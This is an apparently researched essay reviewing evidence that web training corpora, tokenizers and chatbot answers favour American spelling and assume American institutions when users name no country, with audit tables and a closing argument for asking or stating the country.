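### Public broadcasters in a current corpus

The audits of C4 are now dated, because C4 comes from a single 2019 snapshot, whereas the English part of FineWeb covers crawls from 2013 to 2025 and contains more than 15 trillion tokens. Researchers have not yet published a full breakdown of FineWeb by country. The closest thing is an audit of state-owned and public media by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They found the web addresses of the outlets listed in a media database and extracted every matching page from the corpus. The database includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets.

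The United States has the most English pages, 15.7 million. Australia has 6.67 million, Britain 6.35 million, Canada 4.98 million and Ireland 2.65 million, so these four countries together have more than the United States. Singapore and South Africa have several million each. Of the American pages, 58% come from outlets that the American government funds to reach audiences abroad, such as Voice of America. The remaining American pages number about 6.5 million, roughly as many as Australia or Britain has.

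By these numbers, FineWeb contains a great deal of professional reporting on Australian, British, Canadian and Irish affairs. If a model trained on it gives an Australian the American tax deadline, the reason is probably not a complete lack of Australian text. But public media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl, and they aren't representative of the news as a whole. Private companies dominate American news, so a count of public broadcasters leaves out most American political reporting. It also understates Indian reporting, because India's state media work mainly through radio and television. The totals also count some pages more than once, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls.

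From late 2024, the number of pages from independent public media fell sharply, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers barring web crawlers. State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English public-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. A corpus built only from the newest crawls would therefore contain much less BBC reporting than FineWeb as a whole. Whether it would be more American overall depends on how many American newspapers have also barred crawlers.

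### From American text to American politics

A page can be American by all of these measures and have no political content. Google's patent search supplied more tokens to C4 than any other website. Most of the patents were American, but more than a tenth came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and many of those had been machine-translated into English. A translated Japanese patent would be on an American server and may well use American spelling, but it would not teach a model about American politics.

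Non-Americans also write about American politics. British, Irish and Australian newspapers report on American presidential elections at length, in British spelling. Even a perfect count of authors by nationality could therefore understate how much text about American politics the training data contains.

Web addresses reserved for governments provide firmer evidence. Only American government bodies can use .gov, and Dodge and colleagues report that a significant part of C4 came from .gov sites. They also found 33.9 million tokens from .mil, which the American military uses, and 1.2 million from .mod.uk, which Britain's defence ministry and armed forces use. The American total is about 28 times the British one, though the American forces have only about nine times as many regular personnel. Military websites are a narrow sample of government, but their authorship and subject are fairly certain.

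Counting the countries that a text names gives a better idea of what it is about. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) did this for the training data of BERT, an early Google language model, and found that how often a country was named correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). On that pattern, training data would mention Britain or Canada much more often than Nigeria, whose economy is far smaller.

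Counting country names misses much of the text that matters most for presupposition. American reporters writing for Americans say "the Senate", "the Supreme Court" or "the filing deadline" without naming the country, because their readers know which one is meant. Local reporters in Canada or India do the same. When a user's question doesn't name a country either, this unlabelled writing is probably its closest match in the training text. Nobody has sorted this writing by country.

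Quality filters may increase the importance of news. Lucy and colleagues tested a filter that prefers pages resembling those linked on Reddit. When it kept the top tenth of all pages, it kept almost a third of those from news and media sites. A corpus filtered this way contains proportionally more news than the web does, so its political balance depends more on which countries' newspapers it includes.

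The exact American share may matter less to a chatbot's default country than whether it is the largest share. Even the lowest figure for C4, 51%, would make the United States the most likely country for a question with no cues, as in the income-tax example. This holds only if the American share is about as high among pages on tax, voting or employment law as it is in the whole corpus. Judging by the military websites and the public broadcasters, it could be higher in some areas of government and much lower in some kinds of news.

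### Closed models

None of these counts is possible for a closed model, because they all require the text or at least the web addresses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide what to reveal about their training data. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. The figures that companies have published are for language. Nayeem and Rafiei cite about 93% English for GPT-3 and nearly 90% for Claude 2, both now old models, but these figures don't show how much of that English is American.

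Closed models probably share much of their training text with the public corpora, since Common Crawl is open to everyone. Outsiders don't know how much weight a company gives Common Crawl, which books and newspapers the company has licensed, or how much text it has generated with earlier models. Any of these could make the mixture more or less American.

Researchers can try to infer where a model's training text came from by studying the model's behaviour. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) measured how well two families of models predicted English social media posts from 130 countries. Both families did better on posts from North America and Britain, which suggests that their training data contained more text from there. But posts from some countries may be harder to predict because they mix languages or use more slang. The method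 also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which the companies behind the main chatbots generally don't provide.

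## American wording in tokenizers, predictions and output

About three quarters of the spellings in the public web corpora are American. Nayeem and Rafiei found the same preference in tokenizers and in models' predictions and answers. Some of this preference may have other causes, and the models they tested are no longer the best available.

### Tokens per word

Most tokenizers start with single characters and repeatedly join the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, until they reach a set number of tokens. If the sample contains more American text than British, "traveler" may need fewer pieces than "traveller".

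Nayeem and Rafiei used their list of word pairs to count tokens per word in nine tokenizers. GPT-4's tokenizer uses an average of 2.73 tokens for the American spellings and 2.86 for the British ones, a gap of 4.8%. In eight of the nine, British spellings take about 3% to 5% more tokens. The exception is the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian model, which uses slightly fewer tokens for British spellings, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Where the vocabulary differs, the British words take 13% to 19% more tokens in all nine.

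Part of the spelling gap may come from word length rather than the training text. British spellings often have more letters than American ones, as in "colour", "travelling" and "programme", and longer words tend to need more tokens. A tokenizer built from balanced text might therefore still use slightly fewer tokens for American spellings.

A developer's country does not reliably indicate where its tokenizer comes from. Stability AI is a British company, but its StableLM-2 tokenizer divides every word on the list, American or British, exactly where GPT-4's does. The two also share 100,256 tokens with identical ID numbers, which could hardly happen by chance, so StableLM-2 is not independent evidence about British tokenizers. Llama-3.3's tokenizer, which extends an American one, matches GPT-4's on 99% of the words, while the tokenizer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matches it on about 70%.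 Reusing a tokenizer saves a developer work, but it also carries over any imbalance in the text used to build that tokenizer.

### The probability of "colour"

A word that takes more tokens isn't necessarily less probable, so Nayeem and Rafiei tested probability separately. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and compared the average negative log-probability per token. For the strictest test, they used only spelling pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. Depending on the model, 1,008 to 2,350 pairs met these conditions.

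The test covered five small open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The table shows how much higher the loss per token was for the British sentence than for the American one.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

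The British spelling was harder to predict in every pair, in all ten versions. That is a little surprising, because the corpora were fairly evenly split on pairs such as "catalog" and "catalogue". Perhaps few of those pairs had equal token counts.

These gaps are small per token but add up over a sentence. At the Llama base model's gap of 0.189 per token, a seven-token sentence is e^(7 × 0.189) times as probable in American spelling as in British, or almost four times. After post-training, it is more than six times as probable. For StableLM-2, post-training raises the ratio from about 4 to about 16.

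The gap was larger after post-training in all five families, but this doesn't prove that the post-training data was more American than the web. Post-training often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, which could widen an existing gap even if the new data were balanced. Nayeem and Rafiei say that finding the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as retraining a model on rebalanced data.

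Nothing in these test sentences suggests that the writer is British. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, had already tested whether such a hint helps. They gave T5, a Google model trained on C4, sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, ..., and tree" and compared the probabilities of two spellings of a word in the gap, such as "harbour" and "harbor". T5 gave the American spelling 86% of the probability when the first listed word was American, but gave the British spelling only 61% when that word was British.

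With ten neutral words between the two, the British figure fell to 52%, barely above chance, compared with 73% in C4, T5's training text. T5 therefore followed the British convention less consistently than its training text did. It also failed to apply the pattern reliably to invented words with British or American endings, so it had probably learned the convention largely word by word.

C4's 73% is also evidence that real text is messier than the worked example about "labour", in which one spelling almost ruled out an American writer. Many pages mix the two conventions. T5 is an old model, and current models probably make better use of a cue from several sentences earlier. Whether a cue also changes the political content of an answer is a separate question.

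### What models write

For the last stage, Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 questions that people had typed into a search engine and 300 from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They left out any question containing a word from their list, so that the questions would not suggest a spelling. Each model answered every question twice in about 50 words, once when told to use English and once when told to use British English. Nayeem and Rafiei then classed each answer using DiAlign, their measure of American and British phrasing. The table gives the percentage classed as American.

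| Model | Search questions: English | Search questions: British English | Reddit questions: English | Reddit questions: British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 46 | 68 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74 | 48 | 72 | 39 |
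| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet 2B | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |

By default, 66% to 79% of the answers were American. The developer's country made little difference, since the Chinese and French models scored about the same as the American ones. A request for British English lowered the figure by 24 to 42 points in the seven larger models, but by only 3 to 8 points in StableLM-2, Velvet and Falcon3. Those three are much smaller than the other open models in the table and may be worse at following instructions.

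GPT-4o's 45% may overstate how often it failed to write British English. DiAlign mistook only about one in ten BBC passages for American, so its known errors can't explain a figure that high. But it also responds to subject matter, so it may count an answer about baseball or the American Civil War as American even if the answer uses British spellings such as "colour". Without British writers' answers to the same questions, there is no way to tell how far below 45% the score would fall if every answer were in perfect British English.

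When the models were asked to use British English, the American score averaged 47% in answers of up to 50 words and 59% in those of 76 to 100 words. Models may drift back to American English as they write, but the long answers may also come largely from models that never switched to British English. StableLM-2 barely responded to the request and also overran the word limit the most, averaging 74 words on the search questions and 93 on the Reddit ones.

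In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among linguists, Christian Mair says that the models he tried could not stick to British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. He gives no counts and doesn't name the models.

The models can identify which words are British. *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, from English-Corpora.org, tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini could say if each of 92 informal words was more common in the United States or Britain. GPT-4o's answers differed from the data in a large collection of television dialogue on one word, and Gemini's on two. The words were easy ones, such as "dude" and "bloke", but the result suggests that the models default to American wording more out of habit than from an inability to recognize British words.

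### Other national varieties

The same two models did worse when they had more countries to choose from. English-Corpora.org picked 80 words that are much more common in one of 15 countries than in the others. Both models named the right country for 48 words, and neither did for 17. Both linked "eurosceptic" to Britain and "interprovincial" to Canada, but they assigned "long-gun" to the United States. In the website's data, that word is most typical of Canada, where politicians argued for years over a national register of rifles and shotguns.

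Somewhat newer models still have trouble recognizing which variety of English a whole conversation is in. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, including Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had language models write conversations in American English and convert them into eight other varieties: Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Native speakers, many of them linguists, checked the conversion rules. The tested models then had to identify the variety of each conversation or choose the reply that suited it. Even the best were right only about 70% of the time.

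Canadian English was the hardest variety to identify. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly in 33% of conversations and called it American in 31%. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, called it American in 69%. Models also tended to mistake Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. If a model used its guess about the variety to choose a country, an Irish user could get British rules instead of American ones.

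The researchers saw the same tendencies when they used models to convert the conversations. When told to write Australian English, a model changed "eggplant" to the British "aubergine", although Australians say "eggplant". For Canadian English, it used "organise", although Canadians usually write "organize". In grammar, the models tended towards American patterns even when instructed otherwise, so the researchers had them apply the rules one at a time.

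After extra training on these artificial conversations, Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved from about 30% to about 90% on the shortest ones, and from 39% to 58% on real writing and speech from six countries. The smaller gain on real text is a better guide to what users would notice, because the artificial conversations follow rules that a model can learn.

An earlier study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 about 50 letters, text messages or social media posts by speakers of each of ten varieties of English and asked it to reply. British spelling appeared in 59% of the Indian letters but in only 9% of the replies. American spelling, absent from the letters, appeared in 36% of the replies. British spelling also fell from 45% of the posts from Britain to 5% of the replies to them.

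They also chose ten typical features of each variety and counted how many carried over into the replies. The share was 78% for American English and 72% for British, but 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and 2% to 4% for the other five. The British figure overstates how much British English the model retained, because eight of the nine British features that carried over at all are equally correct in American English. A reply in plain American English could therefore score well on both.

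Users may want a chatbot to understand their English and use their spelling, but not to copy their grammar. When told to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 did, but native speakers rated its replies 18% more stereotyped. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". The native speakers who advised Oh and colleagues judged that a model should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference work on English dialects, depending on the variety. In 81% of cases in a later comparison, other native speakers preferred replies that followed this advice. They preferred replies with more dialect features in 4%.

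Asking a model for a national variety of English by name can produce a caricature. In the discussion among linguists, Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to rewrite the summary of an academic paper in Nigerian English. The result was full of Nigerian Pidgin, including phrases such as "dem no sabi local matter" (roughly, "they don't understand local matters"). Pidgin is widely spoken in Nigeria, but it is not the standard English of the country's courts and universities, and Kuteeva points out that nobody would accept the text as academic writing. Mair says that asking for Jamaican English similarly produces a lot of Jamaican Creole. These are individual experiments with a few prompts, so they can't show how often this happens or whether newer models do the same.

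More often, people ask a chatbot to polish their writing. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a conference paper by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang on models that rewrote Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. On average, the models removed about 10% of the expressions that mark the writer's variety of English. Mistral-7B removed the most, 20.5%, and Qwen3-8B removed the least, 3.5%. Both are small models, so the figures may not apply to the leading chatbots.

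Commentators have also suggested an influence in the other direction, attributing ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to Nigerian workers who helped train it. If they are right, raters' own English would pass into a model, as the post-training explanation requires. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked the phrase "delve into" in a large collection of online news. It was most common in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and Nigeria was not near the top. This weakens the theory but doesn't refute it, because the original claim was about Nigerian business English, not news.

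### Wording and institutions

A few American and British word pairs name different institutions. Nayeem and Rafiei list "Department of Defense" and "Ministry of Defence" among their examples of American and British usage. If a model treated these as interchangeable and used the British term in an answer about American military spending, it would attribute the Pentagon's budget to the British government.

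For most words, the variety of English doesn't determine which country a sentence is about. "You should enrol with your county clerk" uses British spelling but names an American institution, while "You should enroll with the Australian Electoral Commission" uses American spelling and names the right institution for an Australian. DiAlign ignores the names of organizations, so it would not detect which country's institution a sentence names. The sentences used in the prediction tests mention no institutions, and Fleisig and colleagues used messages about everyday life. All these studies found that models favour American wording, or at best American and British wording over other kinds, but none measured which country's laws or government a model defaults to.

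## Which country's institutions models assume when none is named

Tests of chatbots' legal knowledge usually name the place. *Place Matters* (2025), for example, asks about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Wang and Suresh left the place out, so a model had to assume a country or answer without one. Their audit is the most direct evidence on whether models assume American institutions. The LocQA test compares more English-speaking countries, and *WildSEEK* uses real questions that people asked chatbots.

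### Sixty topics without a country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short topics for which the answer depends on the country, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Legal protections for freedom of expression". They chose the topics by reviewing collections of legal questions and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher wrote each topic in English and Mandarin Chinese.

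Seven models answered, four from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model received every topic in both languages under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. One condition had no system prompt. Another used an instruction to be a helpful assistant and to answer directly and concisely. The third used an instruction to give only one answer, the model's "single best response". Sixty topics, seven models, two languages and three conditions make 2,520 answers.

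One bilingual coder read all the answers without knowing which model had written which. An answer counted as American if it relied on the United States alone, by name or through an institution such as the IRS. Answers that relied on any other single jurisdiction apart from China went into one category, so the coding doesn't distinguish British, Indian and European Union answers. The remaining answers named several countries without settling on one, stayed general or, rarely, missed the topic. A second coder repeated 150 of the answers and chose the same category for 83%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78.

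The table shows the results for the English prompts, in per cent.

| System prompt | Models | American | Chinese | Other single jurisdiction | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American-built | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | Chinese-built | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| Helpful | American-built | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Helpful | Chinese-built | 18.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
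| One answer | American-built | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer | Chinese-built | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

With no system prompt, the American-built models mostly compared countries or made general statements, such as that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates. Of their 240 answers, 70 were purely American, one was purely Chinese, and two relied on another country. A British or Indian user would very rarely have received an answer written only for their own country.

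When told to give one answer, the seven models stopped making comparisons, and overall they chose the American framework for 74.5% of the English prompts. That figure measures which country comes first when a model has to choose, not the share of ordinary answers that are American. The instruction is also odd for a topic like "Air and water pollution control regulations", where the easiest way to give a single answer is to name one country's statute. Still, developers do ask for short, direct answers in some products, such as voice assistants, which have little room to compare several countries' tax systems.

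Under the same instruction, American-built models relied on a third jurisdiction in 21% of their English answers. Wang and Suresh don't report which topics these answers covered, but some of the 60 topics suit other places better. The United States has no value-added tax, and the European Union's data protection law is better known than any American equivalent. If such topics explain most of the 21%, the models were using the best-known example of each kind of law, which is usually but not always American.

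The share of English answers that were American also varied by model. Over all three conditions, it was 25% for GPT-5.4, 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% for Llama and 54% for Gemini. Gemini's share was about twice GPT-5.4's, although American companies built both. Several of these models are small or cheap versions, and all of them now have successors.

The wording of a few English prompts favours the United States. Two use the spelling "labor" and one uses "defense", while "public transportation" and "student financial aid" are also more American than British. Most of the 60 prompts contain no such wording, so the effect on the totals can't be large. When Wang and Suresh removed each subject area in turn, the gap between English and Chinese prompts hardly changed. A more serious limit is that real users don't type phrases like "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" into a chatbot. They write longer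 messages and may mention where they live.

### What the Chinese-built models add

If American raters were the main source of American defaults, models from Chinese companies should assume the United States less often, or assume China instead. With no system prompt, they showed some sign of both. They gave fewer purely American answers than American-built models (16% against 29%), and 14 of their 180 answers assumed China.

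Once the models had to choose, that difference disappeared. The Chinese-built models chose the American framework for 81% of English prompts and the Chinese one for a single prompt out of 180. The American-built models chose the American framework for 70%, but the gap doesn't show that the Chinese-built models are more American, because only seven models took part and most of the gap comes from the American-built models giving more third-country answers. Still, a company in Hangzhou has no commercial reason to treat the IRS as the standard tax office. The result fits the corpus explanation better than the rater explanation, since English web text is what all seven developers are most likely to have in common.

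The country that models assume depends on the language of the question. Asked in Chinese with no system prompt, the American-built models assumed China 43% of the time and the United States less than 1% of the time. When they had to give one answer, none of their 240 answers was American. Post-training by American companies therefore does not lead their models to assume the United States in every language.

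None of this establishes the cause. Chinese developers may have trained on American models' answers. American companies may also hire Chinese speakers to rate answers in Chinese, and their ratings could produce the same pattern. Companies can also add hidden instructions to the models they serve online, and these could affect the answers.

### Seven English-speaking countries compared

LocQA, which Mor-Lan and colleagues built, can be used to compare how an Australian and a Canadian fare, unlike an audit that puts Britain, India and the European Union in one category. Its 44 questions include "What is the national emergency phone number?", "How often are elections held?" and "When was the constitution signed?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and looked up the correct answers for each of 49 places, 2,156 answers in all. A second annotator checked each translation and answer. For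 English, the places are Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States. India and Nigeria are missing because the researchers aimed for countries with at least a million native speakers of the language.

They put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, with no system prompt or examples. One of the 32, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged the replies, identifying which countries' answers each one presented as correct. It agreed with human judgement on 92% of a sample of 80.

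LocQA has two scores, and only one of them applies to English. The better-known score, which the paper calls Global Bias, measures how often the American answer turns up when someone asks in another language:

Global Bias = observed share of replies containing the American answer − expected share

The expected share accounts for answers that match the American one by coincidence. The legal drinking age in Indonesia is 21, as it is in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right. On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, against an expected 26%, which gives a score of 0.24. Individual models scored from about 0 (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4). The average covers the 11 languages other than English, including French and Hindi, so it doesn't measure American bias in answers to English-speaking users outside the United States, such as someone in Leeds.

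The headline score also makes models look more American than a reader might find them. It counts replies that give the correct local answer and then add the American one, which were the most common case, at 17.5% of replies. One model, asked in Korean for a telephone country code, listed Korea, the United States with Canada, and Japan. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of replies, as when a model was asked in French about the signing of the constitution and gave 17 September 1787. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a strong American presence outside English, while Wang and Suresh found almost no American answers to Chinese prompts, largely because the first team counted any mention of the American answer and the second counted only answers that relied on the United States alone.

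The score was highest, at 0.30, for questions about the state and the country, including those on elections, parliament and the constitution. It was only 0.07 for leisure and culture, so American intrusion seems greater in answers about government than in answers about everyday life. The score for law was 0.05, but that group has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray.

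For English, the relevant score is Regional Bias, which compares countries that share a language. For each country, the researchers divide its share of all matches between the models' replies and the correct answers by the share it would have if the models favoured no country. If three countries have different answers to each of ten questions, for example, a model's replies might match the first country eight times, the second four times and the third three times. The first country has 8 of the 15 matches, or 53%, against an expected third, so its score is 1.6. The second scores 0.8 and the third 0.6. A score above 1 means a country is overrepresented. When several countries have the same answer, a match counts for all of them, and the expected share allows for this.

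In English, the United States was over-represented, with a score above 1, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented. Mor-Lan and colleagues don't single out Britain, Canada or Ireland, which presumably came closer to an even share. FineWeb contains a lot of Australian public broadcasting, so a lack of text probably doesn't explain Australia's under-representation.

This finding agrees with the American lead in the other audit, and it comes from a different set of questions and many more models. The measurement is fairly rough, because each model replied only once to each of the 44 English questions, and the judge could not match 11% of the replies to any country. The wording is not neutral either. "Soccer", "vacation", "middle schoolers" and "driver's license" are American or North American usage, while "parliament" and "prime minister" suggest a country other than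 the United States. The United States has no prime minister, so "How many terms can the prime minister serve?" has no American answer, and a model that replied "two" would be applying the American limit on presidents.

An American unit in an answer is weaker evidence that a model has assumed an American context than an American institution is. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, let seven open models choose the units for facts about named places. The models gave national income per person in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. But they always gave food prices per kilogram for countries that use kilograms and per pound for the United States, and distances between German, Russian, Chinese or Japanese cities in metric units. These models followed the convention for each kind of fact. Economists compare national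 incomes in dollars, so a dollar figure in an answer about Ghana's economy doesn't show that the model assumed an American context.

### Questions from real conversations

The prompts in both audits are artificial, whereas *WildSEEK* draws its 3,077 questions from public logs of chatbot conversations and from a survey in which people donated their own prompts. All are in English, and most concern health, money, safety, law, politics or personal values. A judging model checked the replies for American framing. A reply fails if it treats American rules or agencies as universal when the question indicates no country. The table shows the percentage of replies that failed, with and without web search. Factual questions are those a single source could settle, and analytical questions need comparison, advice or judgement.

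| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | not tested | 10.2 | not tested |

Without search, the three commercial models failed on about 9% of questions on average, compared with 29% on Wang and Suresh's 60 topics. The two figures aren't directly comparable because all of those topics depend on the country, while many real questions do not. For example, any reply to the *WildSEEK* question about foods high in protein passes automatically. Other questions name a country, so the model doesn't have to guess. The failure rate must be higher than 9% among questions where the country matters and the user hasn't named it, but the study doesn't calculate it. Nor does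 it give separate rates for law or politics, which together make up only about a seventh of the questions.

Web search, which lets a model look up the local rule, raised the average failure rate for the three models to 13%. The rate fell for Gemini but roughly doubled for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be because a search engine without a location returns mostly American pages for an English query, but the study doesn't test this.

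In one clear failure, a user asked "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" and the model answered yes, listing the IRS, the Farm Service Agency and the American government's recruitment website. Even this question contains a hint, since "appraisal" is the usual American word for what British surveyors call valuation. Another failing reply is harder to judge. Asked for the easiest way to make the most money, the model suggested food delivery, selling things on eBay or Craigslist, and asking for a raise, most of which would also work in Canada or Britain.

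The two human annotators also found the criterion difficult. Before discussing their disagreements, they had a kappa of only 0.28 on American framing, and discussion raised it to 0.40, the lowest value for any criterion. The judging model matched the final human label on 83% of 31 test replies, so its error rate on that sample was higher than most of the failure rates in the table. Differences of two or three points between models are therefore not meaningful, though the large ones probably are.

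Courts have noticed the same tendency. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that chatbots' view of the law is "often based heavily on US and historic law". It lists American spelling and references to overseas cases among the signs that AI may have written a submission. The guidance gives no figures, so it is evidence only of what judges expect to see. It also notes that a chatbot may be some litigants' only source of advice, and that they rarely have the skills to check it.

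Chatbots can also give emergency numbers for the wrong country, though this varies greatly by product. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes an experiment in which researchers sent chatbots increasingly alarming messages and found that getting the right emergency number was the biggest problem. According to Scienceline, 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave numbers for a different country, though not necessarily the United States. But in a December 2025 test by The Verge, ChatGPT and Gemini gave a reporter in London the correct British crisis lines without being asked. When the reporter used a VPN to appear to be elsewhere, the numbers changed to match.

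The leading chat apps can use a person's approximate location, at least for emergencies. Wang and Suresh, and separately Mor-Lan and colleagues, tested models without that information. Their results describe what a model assumes when given only the question, and they may overstate how often people using a model company's own app get an American answer. Thousands of other products run on the same models, and their builders decide whether to pass on the user's location.

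### Political categories

There is now reasonably good evidence on which country's institutions models assume, but evidence is much harder to find on whether they use categories such as "liberal", "race" or "free speech" in the American sense.

The existing audits come close to measuring which country's institutions models assume, but none does so directly. Wang and Suresh include freedom of expression, freedom of religion, public assembly, discrimination and the right to form unions among their 60 topics, but report no results by topic. Those results would be useful because the law on these topics differs between countries. An American answer on free expression starts from the First Amendment, which protects most hateful speech. Britain and Canada make it a crime to stir up racial hatred, India's constitution allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech, and Australia's constitution has no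 general guarantee of free speech. A model that answered an Australian's question about free speech by explaining the First Amendment would cite the wrong law and present as settled a balance that Australian law strikes differently.

Discrimination raises a similar problem. American law and debate about discrimination centre on race, especially the legacy of slavery and segregation. In India much of the argument is about caste and about reserved places in universities and government jobs, and in Northern Ireland it has long been about religion. In Britain "Asian" usually means someone whose family comes from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while many Americans think first of East Asia. The check for American framing in *WildSEEK* lists American regulators, dollar amounts, insurance schemes, employment law and professional bodies, but not party labels or racial categories, so a reply that called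 Australia's Liberal Party left-wing could pass.

Research on political stance often builds American categories into its method. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares what models write with speeches in the US Congress, using two sets of 1,000 two-word phrases, one typical of Democrats and the other of Republicans. This is a reasonable way to place a model between the two American parties, but it can't show whether the model applies American categories to British or Indian politics, because it scores every text on an American scale. If a model wrote a defense of the National Health Service in the language of a Conservative minister, the method would score it, if at all, as some mixture of Democrat and Republican.

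*A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (2023) provides some evidence about the material that models might learn from. It compared what people find on Google, ChatGPT, YouTube and Wikipedia when they look up the same terms in different languages. French YouTube videos about "liberalism" often discussed neoliberalism, a doctrine of free markets. English videos didn't mention neoliberalism and focused on liberals versus conservatives or the left versus liberals. Most of the English videos came from large channels such as CrashCourse and PragerU, both American. This fits the idea that English-language explanations of politics use American categories, but the finding covers one word on one platform and compares languages, not English-speaking countries. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot would pass those categories on to a user in Melbourne.

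### Whether an American default is a sensible guess

A model that doesn't know the user's country has to assume something, and a defender of the American default can argue that the United States is the best single guess because it probably has more users of English-language chatbots than any other country. On this view, the default that the audits found is reasonable.

LocQA gives this argument some support. Across all the languages with more than one country, countries with more speakers tended to have higher Regional Bias scores (a correlation of 0.64). Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines". But scores rose much less with population than they would if models guessed a country by population. The increase was about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers. At that rate, the United States, which has roughly 60 times as many speakers as New Zealand, would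 score only about 0.34 higher. The United States has more than half the combined population of the seven English-speaking countries in LocQA. A model that picked one country for each question in proportion to population would give it a score above 3, at least on questions where no two countries share an answer. The actual increase is probably smaller because many replies list several countries.

A country's population is a poor guide to its share of a model's users, which the model can't learn from web text. Even the best single guess about a user's country can be wrong most of the time. If 40% of users were American and no other country had more than 15%, the United States would be the best guess, but it would be wrong for 60% of users.

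The stronger reply is that a model doesn't need to bet. Let p be the probability that the user is American, W the cost to the user of following rules from the wrong country, and c the cost of answering a short question about where they live. Assuming the United States costs (1 − p) × W on average, so asking is better whenever

W > c / (1 − p)

If p is 0.6, asking is worthwhile when a wrong answer would be more than 2.5 times as bad for the user as having to answer an extra question. If p is 0.9, the threshold rises to 10 times. Missing a tax deadline or losing an employment claim is far worse than typing ten one-line replies. A wrong answer about the shape of a stop sign does so little harm that a model may as well guess. The formula assumes that users never notice the mistake. Some would, which lowers the average harm, but people new to a country are the least likely to notice.

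Stating which country an answer covers is even easier. Opening with "In the United States" adds four words and no extra turn. It also makes the assumption visible, so a user in Dublin can see at once that the answer is about another country.

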